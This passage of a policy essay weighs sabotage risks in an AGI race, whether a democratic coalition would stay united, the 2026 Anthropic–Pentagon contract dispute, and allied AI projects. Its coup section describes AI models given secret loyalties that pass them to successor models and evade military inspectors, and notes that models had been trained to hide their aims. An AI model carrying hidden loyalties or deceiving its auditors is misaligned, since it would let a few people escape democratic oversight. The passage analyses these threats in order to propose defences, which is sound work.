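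RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises give some idea of how American officials might approach the question. In one scenario, participants considered what to do if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were more inclined to recommend action against China's AI progress. How seriously participants took the riskier options depended on how valuable they thought being first was. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a Chinese AGI would bring a lasting advantage. If it cannot, officials in a real crisis would have to rely on what they already believed.

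### What weak sabotage would mean for a democratic lead

The coalition's rivals will decide whether to attack based on how well they believe sabotage would work. Even if sabotage turned out to be weak, which would seem to help the coalition keep its lead, rivals might still try it if they expected it to succeed.

| | Rival thinks sabotage would work | Rival thinks sabotage would fail |
|---|---|---|
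| **It would work** | The coalition must bargain, slow down or risk losing much of its project | The coalition keeps a lead that it could not have defended |
| **It would fail** | The rival attacks, the project survives and both sides risk war | The coalition keeps its lead, unless the rival tries something more drastic |

In the earlier example of an open cyberattack, sabotage was worthwhile for the rival if it would remove at least 24 per cent of the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders think it would remove 60 per cent, but American defences have cut this to 10 per cent. They think attacking would avert a loss of 30 and bring an expected loss of 12, so they attack. In fact the attack averts a loss of only 5, so it was a mistake, but the United States has still suffered it and a one in ten chance of war.

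The coalition would therefore need to show that its defences work, but explaining them in detail would help attackers find the gaps, and keeping them secret would leave Beijing to guess whether they work. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States protects its AI, promises massive retaliation and hides its progress. This secrecy might make an attack harder to time, but it could also lead China to think that the Americans were closer to superintelligence than they were.

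Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. Advocates of a democratic lead will find this advice hard to follow, because they have to persuade their own governments that being first will be decisive, and Chinese officials can read their essays too. Mueller adds that AI companies are heard more on the subject than the US government is, and that they have strong reasons to make big promises to investors.

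Fear of sabotage would also make it harder for the coalition to use its lead to work on safety. If it paused for six months just short of superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner imagines, its rivals would have six more months to attack. Its defences would have to hold throughout the pause, and its leaders would have to trust those defences enough not to end the pause early.

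## Whether the leading coalition would stay united and democratic

A coalition of democracies that won the AI race without a war would still have to share its new power among its members and keep that power under democratic control. If it failed, one government, or a few people inside it, would rule the world, which is close to what Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the democracies to prevent.

### The safeguards the proponents rely on

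Aschenbrenner would rely on the courts, the constitution, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders as checks on the use of superintelligence. He points out in Situational Awareness that these institutions already restrain armed forces that could seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country. He admits that hardly anybody has worked out how the checks would operate in practice.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies second among those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under strict controls, because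 democracies may need both to defend themselves.

Amodei doubts that existing law is enough. The US Constitution restricts searches, but he thinks it would probably let the government record every conversation held in public. People could never listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were disloyal. He would support new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to close such gaps.

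### Why fewer people could seize power

These safeguards depend heavily on people who can refuse orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the White House. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. A third official obeyed, but the uproar helped end Nixon's presidency.

Suppose a coup needs the support of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of giving it. The chance that all 20 do is about 1 per cent. If AI-controlled weapons cut the number needed to two, the chance would rise to 64 per cent.

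Real officers' decisions depend on one another because each watches what the others do, and a small force can win if everyone else stands aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where sixty troops deposed the president in 1967. The paper argues that mature democracies have rarely had coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robot soldiers would have that loyalty only if someone designed them to have it.

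Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning to warn of a coup by a chief executive, but he doesn't apply it to the government. If AI replaces soldiers as well as programmers, a general may no longer be able to block an illegal order by withholding troops, because AI could carry it out without them.

### The routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and his co-authors describe how a leader could seize power using AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to do so.

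| Route | How it would work | Some proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Military robots obey the head of state even when an order is illegal | Train them to refuse illegal orders; divide control among many officers |
| Secret loyalty | The head of an AI project hides a loyalty to himself in models that the armed forces later use | Outside audits of models, training data and code; several suppliers |
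| Hacking | A small group with much better AI takes over some military robots and disables others | Give the best tools to defenders first; simple off switches that people control |
| Secret arsenal | A group uses AI and automated factories to build its own force | Inspect any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons |
| Gradual takeover | A leader uses AI for propaganda and political strategy, and replaces officials with loyal systems | Forbid government AI to serve a party; give all major parties access to strategic AI |

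A secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. The head of a project might replace most of its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model would do the same to its successor, until the armed forces bought robots based on one of these models. Military inspectors might not find the loyalty, particularly if the project's AI was far better than their own. When the study came out, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

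A rule that AI must obey the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about what the law is. A president could lie to the system about events, or use a better AI to search for a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson and colleagues considered having AI systems defer to a court or committee, but realised that the committee could then stage the coup. They suggest testing military AI on a very large number of difficult cases before it is deployed. They also tentatively suggest banning AI weapons from firing at a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would have to deal with any human uprising.

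That last rule seems the most useful of these proposals, because outsiders could easily see if someone broke it. It would protect less against a gradual takeover, because a popular president might never need to fire on anyone.

### What a single project would change

A merger of the leading AI companies would make most of these routes easier. Nobody outside the merged project would know enough to audit its models, and the project's own AI could not be trusted to audit them because it might be compromised. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems.

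Suppose each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty in its models. If one project supplies all the military's AI, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody secretly controls all of it. If three developers supply a third each, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 3 per cent. The chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27 per cent, so there could be more plots, but a plotter would usually control only a third of the military's AI and face opposition from the rest. The advantage of using several suppliers disappears if all three use the same company's AI to design their systems.

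Davidson and his co-authors would avoid centralisation unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, such as racing and theft. If a government did centralise, they would want several companies to sell access to the project's models, and courts, legislative committees and ideally allies to help oversee it. They also suggest that the legislature might have to approve both the appointment and the removal of the project's leaders. The Senate confirmation that Aschenbrenner describes would cover only appointments, so a president could still dismiss a director who refused an improper order.

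### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Davidson and colleagues thought contracts were a particularly promising way to divide power over AI, because a company could refuse some uses and the government could refuse others. Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that idea in 2026.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the later court opinion:

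- In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.
- On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

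President Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. As Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

In court, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department which distrusted the company could simply stop buying from it. At another hearing, Justice Department lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not check them the way it checks hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That concern is reasonable in general, since anyone who worries about secret loyalties should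 want the armed forces to be suspicious of their suppliers.

But in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had not acted as if it feared sabotage, because it had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring the company a risk. She ruled the designation unlawful and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported.

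The Pentagon had also used a second law, and an appeals court in Washington heard that part of the case. In May, two of its three judges asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On 25 September the same two outvoted the third and upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the ruling a troubling precedent. Other suppliers may well conclude that they could lose all their defence work if they insist on limits.

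The Pentagon had a serious democratic argument. Voters choose the government, not Amodei, and Aschenbrenner would agree that a company's chief executive should not decide what the armed forces may do. The rulings do not show that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. But a contract that allows every lawful use protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Amodei, for example, thinks the law probably permits recording all public conversations.

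The courts gave Aschenbrenner's argument some support. Lin had blocked the wider ban on Claude by late March, within weeks of the designation, so judges can act quickly against a president. But the appeals court did not rule until nearly seven months after Hegseth's decision, about three weeks after the deadline for removing Claude. At the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner expects in an intelligence explosion, AI would make almost six years of ordinary progress during a case that long.

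### What the allies contribute

The American lead depends on companies in allied countries. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), describes how narrow the supply chain is. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that China lacks, and the German company Zeiss supplies their optics. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and South Korea leads in the fast memory they use.

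The Netherlands could in theory delay deliveries of ASML's machines or refuse to maintain those already in Taiwan, but ASML depends on American technology, including lasers from its own American division, so Washington can restrict its sales too. Europe also depends on the United States for military protection, cloud services and energy. National governments mostly decide export controls, so the European Union would find it hard to reach a joint decision quickly. Negele and colleagues present such moves against the United States as extreme cases rather than recommendations.

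Europe's market is a second source of influence. The European Union has about 440 million consumers, and American companies will need foreign customers if a single training run costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the leading AI companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. But customers have less influence over a government that withholds its best AI for security reasons. Even the Biden administration, which was friendly to alliances, did not treat all allies as equal partners. It planned to limit chip sales to 18 EU member states, though its successor revoked the rule.

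Timing further weakens the allies' bargaining position. If the Netherlands stopped supplying chipmaking machines during an intelligence explosion, the United States would still have the chips it had already bought. The threat would be much stronger several years earlier, but fewer leaders would then believe it was worth making.

### Whether the United States would share control

Aschenbrenner says that allies would provide helpful checks on American power, but he also wants the large computing clusters built in the United States. An ally that has sent its researchers and chips to an American site has little left to bargain with.

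Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, proposes giving allies something stronger. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later.

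The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, deploying it, or choosing the basic aims that developers train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. A president who wanted to deploy AI for an improper purpose would therefore need at least five of the eight allied founders to agree.

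Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy would. Each member would fear domination by the others, and few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so most of them are unlikely to want it at the same time. This seems right, though a large ally can pressure small ones, and the argument doesn't apply to decisions that the US government could make alone.

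The proposal also has to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut all of them down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the people operating an American data centre could copy the decrypted weights unless the chips were designed to hide them.

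Washington might accept these terms in return for money, foreign researchers and first claim on the best chips. Forethought also lists threats that allies could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines or selling them to China. The threat to sell to China would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would endanger the allies too. Forethought's better suggestion is that a few democracies agree among themselves before they approach the United States.

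In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and Trump rejected global regulation again in Shenzhen in November. Neither statement rules out sharing control with close allies, which is different from submitting to a United Nations body. But the administration would not accept two restrictions from an American supplier, so it seems very unlikely to let eight foreign governments switch off its most important weapon. A later president might agree to that, particularly if the allies had something the United States could not do without.

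### What the allies could do instead

Allies could try to build advanced AI without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that middle-sized powers must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI or let their economies and armed forces fall behind. If they depend on it, its owners can cut them off, copy their data or keep the best models for themselves. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who criticised MAIM.)

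The proposed partnership would pool computing power, data and researchers, as European countries pooled their aircraft industries in Airbus. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who have left for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to come back.

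Computing power is the bigger obstacle. By the memo's count, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Five planned European facilities might add 500,000 chips by 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI alone expected to own more than a million by the end of 2025. The memo projects that a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. Aschenbrenner expects one to cost hundreds of billions, roughly ten times as much or more.

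Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership could rely on finding better methods instead of matching American spending, and that it would be useful even if it never took the lead. The second point is plausible, since a country with a decent model of its own is harder to threaten with a complete cut-off. But they acknowledge that the partnership would need American chips. Washington could then slow a project meant to make its allies less dependent on the United States.

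An allied project that caught up would help keep the United States democratic. Its experts could audit American models, and no American president or executive would have the only superintelligence. But American developers would also face another close competitor, which would leave them less time to spend on safety unless the two projects agreed to slow down together.
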